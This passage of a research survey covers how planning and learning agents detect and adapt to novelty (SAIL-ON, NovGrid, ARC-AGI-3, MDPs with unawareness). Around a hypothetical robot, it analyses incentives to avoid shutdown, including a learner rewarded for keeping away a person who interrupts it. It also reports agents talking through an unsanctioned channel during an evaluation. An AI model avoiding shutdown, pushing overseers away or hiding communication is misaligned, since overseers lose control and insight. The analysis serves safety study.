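Charles River Analytics' Coltrane, another SAIL-ON system, can change more than the numbers in its model. Its name is short for Compositionally Organized Learning to Reason about Novel Experiences (Charles River Analytics, *Open-World AI*). Coltrane represents the environment's dynamics as a program in an ordinary programming language (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Coltrane*). When the environment changes, it generates small alterations to this program and judges how probable each is, given its few observations, a method called probabilistic program synthesis. It then plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the ones that turn out well.

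HYDRA and Coltrane could reach the same answer if the cart became heavier, but they could differ if a steady wind began to push it. HYDRA's CartPole++ model has no parameter for wind, while Coltrane could in principle add a new force to its program. Loyall and colleagues report that Coltrane regained its earlier performance, and sometimes exceeded it, in an external evaluation and in their own demonstrations.

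The greater freedom makes the search harder. *PoE-World* (2025) studies agents that learn a program for their world from scratch. It notes that such programs need much less data than neural networks, but that searching for one large program has not scaled well beyond simple grid worlds. Its approach draws on the idea of many interacting experts. Coltrane has an easier task because it starts from a program that was right until the change.

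### A planner that falls back on learning

A third design gives the agent something to try when it can find no repair. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, published in 2024, combine a planner with neural networks and test the result on the pogo-stick task. The planner represents each action by an operator, which states the conditions the action needs and the effects it has. When an operator fails, the agent's response depends on how it failed:

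- If a condition no longer holds, for example because a thief has taken the materials, the agent corrects its description of the world and plans again.
- If only some of the expected effects occur, it rewrites the operator's effects and plans again.
- If no effects occur, it can repeat the action, test extra conditions such as holding a tool, or try related actions and objects.
- If all of this fails, a reinforcement learner looks for a new way to achieve the effect. It earns a reward when the effect holds and the planner can complete the task from there.

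The learner can produce behavior that no edit to an operator describes. In one test, the evaluators added birch trees, which yield no rubber, while the familiar oaks still did. The agent could have tried an oak after failing with a birch, but the developers had limited this remedy to actions on a single object to keep the search small, and collecting rubber involves both a tap and a tree. The learner instead cut down every birch, which left the planner with only oaks to choose from. The agent completed its task without recording that birches give no rubber.

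Goel and colleagues evaluated the architecture on 288 changes, including 72 that the developers did not know about while building it. The table reports the SAIL-ON detection measures and the share of tasks completed after the change.

| Version of the agent | Correctly detected trials | Trials with a false alarm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and symbolic search | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
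| With a model of other characters | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With the reinforcement learner | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

The version that detected the most changes completed the fewest tasks. Goel and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the learner's experiments alter the surroundings, other characters react, and the agent treats their reactions as another novelty to explore. They ran each version only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

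The differences between types of change are much larger. When other characters behaved in new ways, the basic version detected the change in 61.1% of trials but completed 94.4% of tasks. When the environment as a whole changed, it detected the change in 92.2% of trials but completed 41.1% of tasks. This agrees with the SAIL-ON finding that detecting a change and coping with it do not always go together.

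### Keys, doors and lava in NovGrid

Agents that learn entirely by reinforcement have no operators to edit. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides a test for them in a small grid world. In one example, a learner must pass through a locked door to reach a goal and discovers that a yellow key opens it. Then, without warning, the yellow key stops working and a blue one opens the door instead. The room looks the same, but the learner's habit of fetching the yellow key no longer gets it to the goal.

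NovGrid includes metrics for adaptation. Balloch and colleagues illustrate the door change with a typical curve, in which the learner's performance drops sharply when the key changes and rises again as it learns to use the blue key. Such a curve shows how far performance falls, how much it recovers and how long recovery takes. Relearning can be slow, as it was for the DQN in the CartPole++ test.

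Balloch and colleagues also sort changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes it longer, for example when the door needs two keys. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when the door needs no key. A delta, such as the switch from yellow to blue, leaves its length unchanged. Barriers and deltas can make the old behavior fail, which gives the learner evidence that something is wrong. A shortcut may leave the old behavior working, so a learner that always fetches the key will still get through the unlocked door and may never find out that the key is unnecessary.

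Lava makes this problem worse. Entering it normally ends the episode, so learners come to avoid it. In one NovGrid change, lava becomes safe to cross. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that a learner cannot see such a change and has to experience it. A learner that keeps avoiding lava will therefore not discover that it has become safe.

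The robot could be in a similar position if it learned to avoid shutdown because shutdown was permanent, and its owners then installed a timer that restarts it the next morning. If it never shuts down, it can't learn that shutdown is no longer permanent.

WorldCloner, introduced in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023), is designed to speed up relearning. It gives a reinforcement learner a second model made of explicit rules about how the world changes. When a rule fails, WorldCloner detects a novelty, updates the rules and uses them to simulate experience for the learner to practice on. After the key change, the rule that the yellow key opens the door would fail on the first attempt. The agent would still have to try the blue key in the real grid at least once, because the old rules do not imply that it works.

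### How learners notice that something is new

Many detectors rely on prediction error. The agent predicts what comes next and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. HYDRA has one such detector for Science Birds, a neural network that predicts the reward of each shot. Mohan and colleagues measured how well its errors separate changed levels from normal ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting birds and 0.86 when a character turned objects into pigs. It scored only about 0.53 when the change was a new kind of block, a storm, or a character that teleports birds. This detector misses changes that have little effect on the reward. Chance events can also cause false alarms. Goel and colleagues found that their neural detectors sometimes reacted to small random effects, such as where a broken object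 landed.

The same idea works for images. Goel and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, on pictures of the normal game. It should rebuild unfamiliar things badly, so a large error suggests novelty. On changes that an outside team had kept secret, the detector flagged 84.9% of the changed episodes, but also 29.5% of the normal ones. When they tuned it to catch 95% of the changes in a known set, it flagged more than two thirds of the normal episodes.

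A density estimate measures how probable an observation is in the normal world, and very improbable observations count as new. The architecture of Goel and colleagues models other characters this way, giving a probability to every action a character might take. In a separate test, 99.7% of the model's alarms were right, but it caught only 57.3% of the episodes with a change. For example, it missed a rival that had become willing to trade but showed this only when the agent approached it.

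A learner can also train several models on the same experience and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions should be similar where the models have plenty of data and diverge where they have little. This works poorly when a familiar situation starts to behave differently. In the door example, all the models would still predict that the yellow key opens the door. A density estimate would not help either, since the room looks normal. The agent can detect the change only from prediction error, after it has tried the key.

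A detector that is usually right can still raise many false alarms over a long trial. The version with the model of other characters raised 3 false alarms in three runs of 50 normal episodes each, a rate of 2%. Two of the three runs had at least one false alarm. If false alarms are independent, the chance of that happening in any one run is 64%.

### Options that no repair can express

These agents keep the same goal while their models change. HYDRA plans toward a given set of goal states, Goel and colleagues' agent always has to make a pogo stick, and NovGrid keeps the learner's mission and set of actions fixed. Mohan and colleagues' list of possible changes includes giving the agent new controls or a new purpose, but neither could happen in any of their three games.

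Suppose the robot chooses between shutdown and jobs A, B and C in every episode, and repairs its model as HYDRA does. Its designers let it adjust only the distance to each workshop door and how much each job produces. A repair can change which of the four end states is best for the robot's goal, but not how many end states the model has. If a door to job D opens, jobs make up 4 of the 5 end states on the analyst's list, but still only 3 of the 4 on the robot's list after any repair.

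The outcome depends on how the robot encounters the new door. If its plans never lead there, its predictions stay correct and it repairs nothing. It might mistake the door for door A, much as HYDRA's object detector took a new orange bird for a red one. If job D produces more than job A, the repair then raises the model's output for job A until the prediction fits, and the robot prefers job A because of something that only job D offers. Or the robot might recognize that the door is new. HYDRA's set response to unknown objects is to shoot a bird at them in Science Birds and pick them up in PogoStick. But no sequence of edits to the numbers in its model would let the planner choose the door.

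In all three cases, the robot has no reason to keep job D available, because job D is not in its model. The claim that agents tend to keep their options open therefore covers only the options an agent can represent. An agent can also destroy an option it does not represent, as when the agent felled the birches regardless of any other use they might have had.

Goel and colleagues define the value of a novelty by its effect on the task, as the SAIL-ON metrics do. They call a novelty beneficial if it allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance if it neither helps nor hinders. They note that the same architecture could search for novelties if discovery were its goal.

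An agent's model can also omit shutdown. HYDRA's inconsistency score covers only the states HYDRA has recorded. If someone switched HYDRA off halfway through a CartPole++ episode that had gone as predicted, the score would stay close to zero and HYDRA would not repair its model. Even after a hundred such shutdowns, the model would not include an off switch, so the planner would have no reason to avoid one. HYDRA would appear to accept shutdown, but this would not be evidence of how an agent with shutdown in its model would behave.

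The reinforcement learner in Goel and colleagues' architecture could behave differently, because it is rewarded when the plan succeeds, whether or not the model accounts for the earlier failure. Suppose a person repeatedly stopped the agent from collecting rubber but left it running, and one of the agent's actions kept that person away. The reward would favor that action, just as it favored felling the birches. This incentive would not require a count of end states or a model that includes the person. Nobody has run this test on the architecture.

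Newer work expands the planning model. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) adds a built-in reward for exploration, which helps the agent discover new operators. In pick-and-place tasks with unexpected changes, the agent needed less experience than earlier agents that combined planning and learning. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), a language model proposes and checks additions to a robot's planning model for stacking blocks, doing household tasks and operating a microwave. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies adaptation in agents that use a computer's command line.

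A robot that can add operators could make "enter door D" a new action, which would bring its own list of end states to five. What it can represent would depend on the operators that it discovers by exploring or that the language model proposes, rather than on a list of adjustable numbers. It would still need to know how much job D is worth, which a goal defined over the original four end states may not specify.

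## ARC-AGI-3: language-model agents in games without instructions

HYDRA could correct a number in its model, but it could not add a door that its designers had left out. An agent built on a large language model can write down any rule it can express in words or code. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well agents use this ability in a set of small video games without instructions. It was published by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains a series of reasoning tests begun by the researcher François Chollet. The leading language models scored below 1% when it appeared in March 2026, and one of them scored 100% in November.

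### What the player sees and how the score works

At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and a list of the actions it may take. The actions have numbered labels, such as ACTION3, instead of descriptive names, and in some games the agent can also click on a cell. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent gets no list of objects, no rules, no stated goal and no reward for partial progress.

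Each game has several levels that share basic rules, but each level adds new objects, layouts or constraints, so the agent has to keep what it has learned and also revise it. ARC Prize has published 25 games for practice and bases its official scores on unpublished games. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles can lose their value once developers train models on similar material.

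The score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the rule. A level earns 100% if the agent needs as many actions as the human baseline, up to 115% if it needs fewer, and nothing if the agent doesn't finish it. The Decoder reported at the launch that agents needing more actions than people get partial credit, equal to the square of the human action count divided by the agent's. Taking twice as many actions therefore earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so finishing early levels quickly doesn't make up for failing to finish the last one.

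An agent that knows this rule has a reason to explore early, when what it learns can still save actions on later levels, which carry more weight. Suppose a game has three levels with weights 1, 2 and 3, and people need 10 actions for each. One agent uses 20 actions on the first level, half of them on experiments, and then needs 10 on each of the others. It scores (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1)/6 = 87.5%. Another agent finishes the first level in 10 actions but understands the game less well and needs 15 on each of the others. It also uses 40 actions in total, but scores only 53.7%.

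### Painting a picture in cd82

One of the public games, cd82, has six levels. The screen shows a small picture in the top left corner and a container that can hold paint. The agent has to reproduce the picture.

The agent can learn what the buttons do by pressing them. ACTION3 rotates the container and ACTION5 pours the paint. It then has to notice that the container's position determines which side gets the paint, so it must line up the container before pouring. It also has to guess that the picture in the corner is the goal, which no single button press reveals. It needs all of this before it can work backwards from the picture to a sequence of rotations and pours.

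In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 easily learned what individual actions did in one game. By step 4 it had identified that ACTION3 rotates the container, and by step 6 that ACTION5 pours paint, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. But it never connected these facts with each other or with the picture. In another game, cn04, the same model discovered at step 23 that it had to rotate a piece and then place it, but it pursued the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that did not exist.

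Later in the year, performance on cd82 turned out to depend heavily on memory. As of late July, no leading model had solved more than the first level in the official runs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI had let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it grew too long, but had not retrained the model.

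### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize first tested the format in July 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes three public games meant to gather data on people and programs, and a contest added three private ones. Clauday's *ARC-AGI-3* gives the best agent's score in that phase as 12.58%, which isn't comparable with later scores. The preview contest ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains, and it allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. An agent could therefore get far by patiently trying things, an approach that scores almost nothing under the present rule.

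When ARC-AGI-3 launched on March 25, 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score is a reference point. People with no prior knowledge had solved all 135 games, but not everyone necessarily solved every game.

Scores rose quickly from July on and came to depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its choices. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

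The table combines scores from ARC Prize's results page, as of November 20, with scores for the Standard harness. The last three models' Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December 4 results.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Results page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
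| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100.00% |

The results page does not list the harness, but its scores for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match their Provider Adapter runs. GPT-6.2 leads that page with 100.00%, followed by GPT-6 with 99.95% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 99.09%. A game's score can't exceed the share of levels completed, so GPT-6.2 finished every level. With the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads.

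Memory matters more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. A model that loses the record of why it tried something has to work it out again or rely on its notes, and each wasted action lowers the score. The Standard harness makes it easier to compare companies' models on equal terms, but the Provider Adapter score better indicates what an agent can do when it keeps its own working memory.

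Most smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both solve 89.0% of ARC-AGI-1, the series' first test and a set of fixed grid puzzles, but they score 0.42% and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's open competition with a score of 72.56%. The winning programs in that competition are open source and run offline.

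### How the best agents build a model of the game

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. The cost fell from about $48,000 to about $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves.

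Zeng and colleagues built this way of working into a harness called Schema. The agent first decides what the colored cells represent, as objects, variables and relations it can track. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the program. This is the same cycle of prediction, comparison and repair that HYDRA uses, except that Schema's agent writes the whole model itself, including what things exist.

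On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 98.98%. Part of the gain comes from second attempts, since Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. Developers can also study these games while they build a harness. Still, second attempts alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and other successful agents use code in similar ways. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to an open-source agent that plays by writing and running Python. The winning entry in the foundation's paper contest, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, lets a model use code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

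Failures from earlier in the year show what such a program has to get right. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and the reasoning the models wrote down. Most often, as in the game cd82, a model noticed an action's local effect but could not work out how it fit into the game as a whole. Models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout and looked for a ball and a paddle. An agent with this problem has a complete list of states for the wrong game and chooses its actions accordingly.

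Some of the difficulty may come from perceiving the grids rather than from reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based discovery games, includes an experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which replace the grids with short strings. In this experiment, people no longer had an advantage over the models in the number of steps. The comparison is rough because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and the text versions could not copy their logic exactly.

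### How unfamiliar the rules are

How new a hidden game is to a model depends on how well its training prepared it for games of that kind. Claude Opus 5, developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, scored 30.16% on the benchmark in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

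In a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used. If Ning is right, scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen partly because the games have become less novel to the models. These results concern one model in July, and the November models may do better on unusual combinations of rules.

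Neither Witness, which compares different games, nor *DiG-bench*, which compares play with and without the rules given, shows how a model reacts when a rule it relies on stops being true. The levels of ARC-AGI-3 come closer, because each adds something to a game the agent already knows. But the agent can see that a new level has begun and has good reason to expect something new. SAIL-ON's evaluators changed the game without such a signal. An evaluator could do the same in cd82 by letting an agent master three levels, secretly swapping the effects of ACTION3 and ACTION5, and comparing its next moves with those of an agent whose buttons haven't changed. The number of extra actions would measure how much the swap slowed the agent, and the agent's program or notes would show whether it had found the cause.

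### New to the player, known to the designer

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 is new to the player, but its designer wrote the program that produces all of its states, so an analyst could in principle list them all. The agent has no such list, though it knows that something is missing, like the new video game player in the model by Halpern and colleagues.

If the robot's workshop were such a game, the designer could still count four end states and find that continuing is best in 3 of 4 reward assignments, but the robot would start with only colored cells and numbered buttons. After finding the doors, it could add jobs A, B and C to its model, and job D too if that door existed. It could then have a reason to keep job D available.

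Shutdown is harder to discover by experiment. If one of the unlabeled buttons switches the robot off for good, a robot that tries every button will press it and be unable to use what it learned. Until the robot has other evidence about that button, its curiosity makes shutdown more likely, whatever its rewards are. ARC-AGI-3 cannot show how a model would behave once it had such evidence, because unfinished levels earn nothing and continuing to play is part of the task.

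ARC-AGI-3 makes it easier to see whether an agent's model contains a new state, which could not be determined from SAIL-ON's scores. With Schema, a person can check by reading the program. This is harder for the runs with the best official scores, because the Provider Adapter preserves the language model's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize calls opaque, so an analyst can read only what the language model writes out.

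Conversely, an agent can find an option that is missing from the designer's list. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had communicated with one another through an unsanctioned channel during an evaluation. In the robot's case, the missing option would be a side door to job D that only the robot has found. The analyst would still calculate 3 in 4 from four end states, while the robot was choosing among five.

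## Markov decision processes with unawareness: actions the agent has yet to discover

Before a robot discovers a side door to job D, it can plan to look for one but not to use it. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how likely each attempt is to reveal something and how valuable the discovery would be. The tests in the previous sections quantify neither. In 2010 Halpern and colleagues introduced the Markov decision process with unawareness (MDPU), a model that includes both quantities, and proved when an agent that searches for missing actions can count on finding them.

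### The explore action

A Markov decision process with unawareness (MDPU) starts from an ordinary MDP, but the agent knows only some of its states and actions. In every state the agent can also take a special action, explore, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal an action that the agent can use there from then on. Exploring can have its own reward, which is typically lower if the agent discovers nothing. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking, and a player who thinks without finding a new move has lost time.

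Halpern and colleagues consider unknown states less of a problem than unknown actions. An agent that takes a known action and reaches an unknown state becomes aware of that state, and can then use standard learning methods. Unknown actions are harder to discover because an agent can't try an action it doesn't know about.

The discovery probability, D(*j*, *t*), is the chance that attempt *t* reveals a new action when *j* actions are missing and all earlier attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues assume that this chance never falls as *j* rises. How it changes with *t* depends on the search. It rises for someone looking for the power button on a new phone, because each failure leaves less surface to check. It falls when someone looking for a proof takes each failure as a sign that no proof may exist. For an agent that tests candidates at random, the chance stays the same.

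### When a search can fail forever

The main result depends on the sum over all attempts of D(1, *t*), the chance that attempt *t* succeeds when a single action is missing. If this sum is infinite, an agent can learn to play near-optimally, meaning that it can get arbitrarily close to the best long-run average reward with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the sum is finite, there is some gap that no algorithm can guarantee to close.

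The negative half assumes that no single attempt is certain to succeed, that the agent starts out knowing at least two states, that at least one action is missing, and that the highest possible reward exceeds what the known actions can earn. (If the agent starts out knowing only one state, all *j* missing actions may be in that state, and the sum of D(*j*, *t*) is the one that must be finite.) The result holds even for an agent that knows every state, the total number of actions, the effects of the actions it already has and the highest reward.

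Halpern and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. The agent knows the first action. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and what reward it gives, but not what the action is. The chance of finding it on attempt *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², which is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third.

Attempt *k* fails with probability 1 − 1/(*k* + 1)², which equals *k*/(*k* + 1) × (*k* + 2)/(*k* + 1). The chance that the first *t* attempts all fail is therefore

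(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) × … × (*t*/(*t* + 1) × (*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1)).

The 3/2 cancels the 2/3 that follows it, the 4/3 cancels the 3/4, and so on. Only the first and last factors are left, and their product is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)). This is 3/4 after one attempt, about 0.545 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred. It is always above one half, so an agent that searches forever still has no better than an even chance of finding the action. If the known action gives a reward of 1 per step and the missing one gives 10, no algorithm can have an expected average reward above 5.5 per step.

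The table compares this search with two that succeed.

| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Sum over all attempts | Chance that *t* attempts all fail | Attempts for a 90% chance of success | Attempts for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Infinite | 0.9*ᵗ* | 22 | 44 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | Infinite | 1/(*t* + 1) | 9 | 99 |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | About 0.645 | (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)) | Never | Never |

In the second row, the chance of success also shrinks toward zero, but slowly enough that the search still succeeds in the end.

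The general proof uses two inequalities. The first is that 1 − *x* is at most *e*^(−*x*) for any *x* ≥ 0, so the chance that every attempt fails is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the discovery probabilities. This bound goes to zero if the sum is infinite. The second is that if D(1, *t*) never exceeds some number *c* below 1, the chance that every attempt fails is at least (1 − *c*)^(sum/*c*), which is above zero if the sum is finite. In the example, *c* is 1/4 and the sum is 0.645, so this lower bound is 0.476, slightly below the true limit of one half.

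A search can be slow even if the sum is infinite. With a constant chance of 0.1, about seven more attempts halve the probability that the agent has still found nothing. With a chance of 1/(*t* + 1) on attempt *t*, halving that probability takes twice as many attempts in total. If the sum over the first *T* attempts grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*, halving it requires squaring the total number of attempts. Halpern and colleagues show that learning takes polynomial time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *T*, and exponential time in the doubly logarithmic case.

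The assumption that more missing actions never make discovery harder also matters. Suppose instead that the chance of discovery on attempt *t* is 1/(*t* + *j*) when *j* actions are missing, so each attempt is less likely to succeed when more are missing. The chance that *t* attempts all fail is then *j*/(*t* + *j*). In this case, it can help to know a limit on the number of missing actions, even without knowing what they are. An agent that knows at most 10 are missing can explore 90 times and have at least a 90% chance of finding one if any exist. An agent with no such limit can never safely stop, because however many attempts it has made, nine times as many actions could be missing, and it would then have had a 90% chance of finding none.

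### URMAX and the decision to stop looking

Halpern and colleagues prove the positive half with the algorithm URMAX, an extension of the earlier RMAX. Until RMAX has tried an action often enough in a given state to estimate its effects, it optimistically plans as if that action led to the highest possible reward forever. Following such a plan either earns a good reward or leads to an action that RMAX still needs to test. Once it has enough data, RMAX replaces the optimistic guess with the transition frequencies and rewards it has observed.

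URMAX adds exploring to the things to be tested, and so it needs a rule for when to stop. In each state it explores K₀ times, where K₀ is the smallest number *M* for which

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, *M*) ≥ ln(4*N*/δ).

*N* is an upper limit on the number of states, and δ is the risk of failure that the user accepts. After K₀ attempts at exploring in a state, URMAX sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity and never explores there again. With one state, a constant discovery chance of 0.1 and an accepted risk of 10%, the sum has to reach ln 40, or about 3.69, which takes 37 attempts. The probability that all 37 would miss an undiscovered action is about 2%. In the example with the finite sum, the total can't exceed 0.645, so there is no K₀.

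The algorithm does not need to be given the number of states, the number of actions, or the highest reward. It starts with small guesses for these values and keeps raising them. Between increases, it runs its best policy long enough that the time lost to testing hardly affects the average reward.

The agent does have to know D. This is the most questionable part of the model, since D describes how hard it is to find actions the agent has never thought of. Halpern and colleagues treat D as the agent's subjective probability, but the guarantee holds only if discoveries occur at least that often. An agent that overestimates D will stop exploring too early and may miss an action permanently.

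URMAX also doesn't prevent a robot from shutting itself down by mistake, since its optimism can lead the robot to press an untested off switch. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because Halpern and colleagues rate a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If one state is a permanent shutdown that gives no reward, every policy is rated zero, and a robot that switches itself off immediately counts as near-optimal.

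### A simulated robot learns to walk

The model assumes that someone can estimate the probability of discovering a new action. This is possible in principle for a robot that tests movements at random. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) describes using URMAX to teach a simulated DARwIn-OP, a humanoid about 45 centimeters tall with 20 joint motors, to get from the center of an arena to its edge 5 meters away. The reward was the distance the robot gained from the center.

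An action was a sequence of four sets of target positions for the joints and lasted about half a second. The search varied six leg and ankle joints, each with three possible targets, which gives (3⁶)⁴ = 282,429,536,481 possible actions. Most are worthless. Rong and colleagues counted an action as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall, and the constant discovery probability was the share of useful actions among all possible ones.

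They ran three trials of 24 hours each. Before the third, a human expert supplied hints: a rough order of leg movements, a ready-made way of standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested ten possible positions for each ankle, which made the list of possible actions much longer.

| Trial | Possible actions | Useful actions found | Best reward per action, relative to the first trial |
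|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, two targets per joint | 16.8 million | 131 | 1.00 |
| Random search, three targets per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 1.55 |
| Expert hints, ten ankle positions | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 1.93 |

The robot learned more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. The fastest went backwards at 0.084 meters per second, about a quarter of the best known walking speed for this model. Two simpler methods did much worse in the same time. A robot that strung random actions together never got further than 0.34 meters before falling. One that looked for useful actions and then repeated each of them found only one stable gait, which moved at 0.0058 meters per second.

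Each setting was tried only once, so the differences between the rows could be partly luck, and the third trial changed both the hints and the ankle positions. Rong and colleagues also report that the robot did worse with bad hints than with random search.

Random search worked here because there were enough useful actions. If only one of the 282 billion sequences were useful, the discovery chance would still be constant, so the sum would still be infinite and the theorem would still guarantee success. But a 90% chance of finding the action would take about 650 billion random tests, or more than 10,000 years at half a second each. Rong and colleagues prove that if a teacher's help keeps the discovery chance above some fixed level, the learning time depends on the number of useful actions instead of the number of possible ones.

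The robot in this test was unaware only in a limited sense. Its software could generate all 282 billion sequences, but it did not know which ones were useful. Job D is a different kind of omission if the robot's software cannot represent entering that door.

### An expert who mentions what the agent lacks

An agent can also learn of an action by being told about it. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Craig Innes and Alex Lascarides describe an agent that expands its list of actions by talking to an expert who knows the whole problem and is always right. The agent represents each state with a set of variables, such as whether it is raining, and at first it is unaware of some of the variables and some of the actions.

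The expert mostly stays silent. If the agent has been doing badly enough for long enough, the expert points out an action that would have been better than the one the agent just took. If that action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list.

The agent discovers new variables by asking the expert about advice or rewards it can't explain. Suppose the expert tells a coffee-fetching robot on one occasion that it should have picked up an umbrella, and on another that it should have gone straight to the café. If the robot doesn't know about rain, the two occasions look identical to it and the advice seems contradictory. It asks what was different, and the expert answers that it was raining the first time. The agent asks a similar question when it can't find any reward function that fits the rewards it has received, and the expert names a variable that affects them.

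Innes and Lascarides's agent keeps much of what it has learned after each discovery, rather than starting again from nothing. When it learns of a new action, it adds a model of that action's effects and leaves its models of other actions unchanged. A new variable is harder to handle because the agent has no record of its past values. The agent discards its old counts of what happened under which conditions, but keeps the conclusions it drew from them as its new starting beliefs. In the experiments, it moved a tenth of its confidence in each such belief to a version that includes the new variable. For example, if it was 80% sure that getting wet depends only on being outdoors and then discovered rain, it would become 72% sure of that and 8% sure that getting wet depends on both being outdoors and rain. It also keeps its estimates of how good each state is, assuming that the new variable makes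 no difference until experience shows otherwise.

In tests on two standard problems, the agent reached near-optimal behavior. In the coffee problem, it started out knowing one of four actions and one of six variables. In a factory problem with 774,144 combinations of state and action, it started out knowing four of 14 actions and one of 14 variables. An agent that discarded its beliefs at every discovery also learned the best policy for the coffee problem, but it took longer, and it lagged behind in the factory problem.

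The expert's tolerance determined what the agent discovered. With a tolerant expert, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because it was already doing well enough that the expert had no reason to mention it. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run error ends up within the expert's tolerance, provided every variable matters to the best policy, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent discovers every action. A robot that does job A well might never learn of job D, or of shutdown, if the expert never mentions them.

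### Actions that arrive from outside

In many practical systems, people install new actions, so the agent neither searches for them nor asks about them. For example, a recommendation program gets new products to recommend, or a robot gets a new arm. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) models this as an MDP to which an unknown outside process adds actions between episodes, while the states and rewards stay the same.

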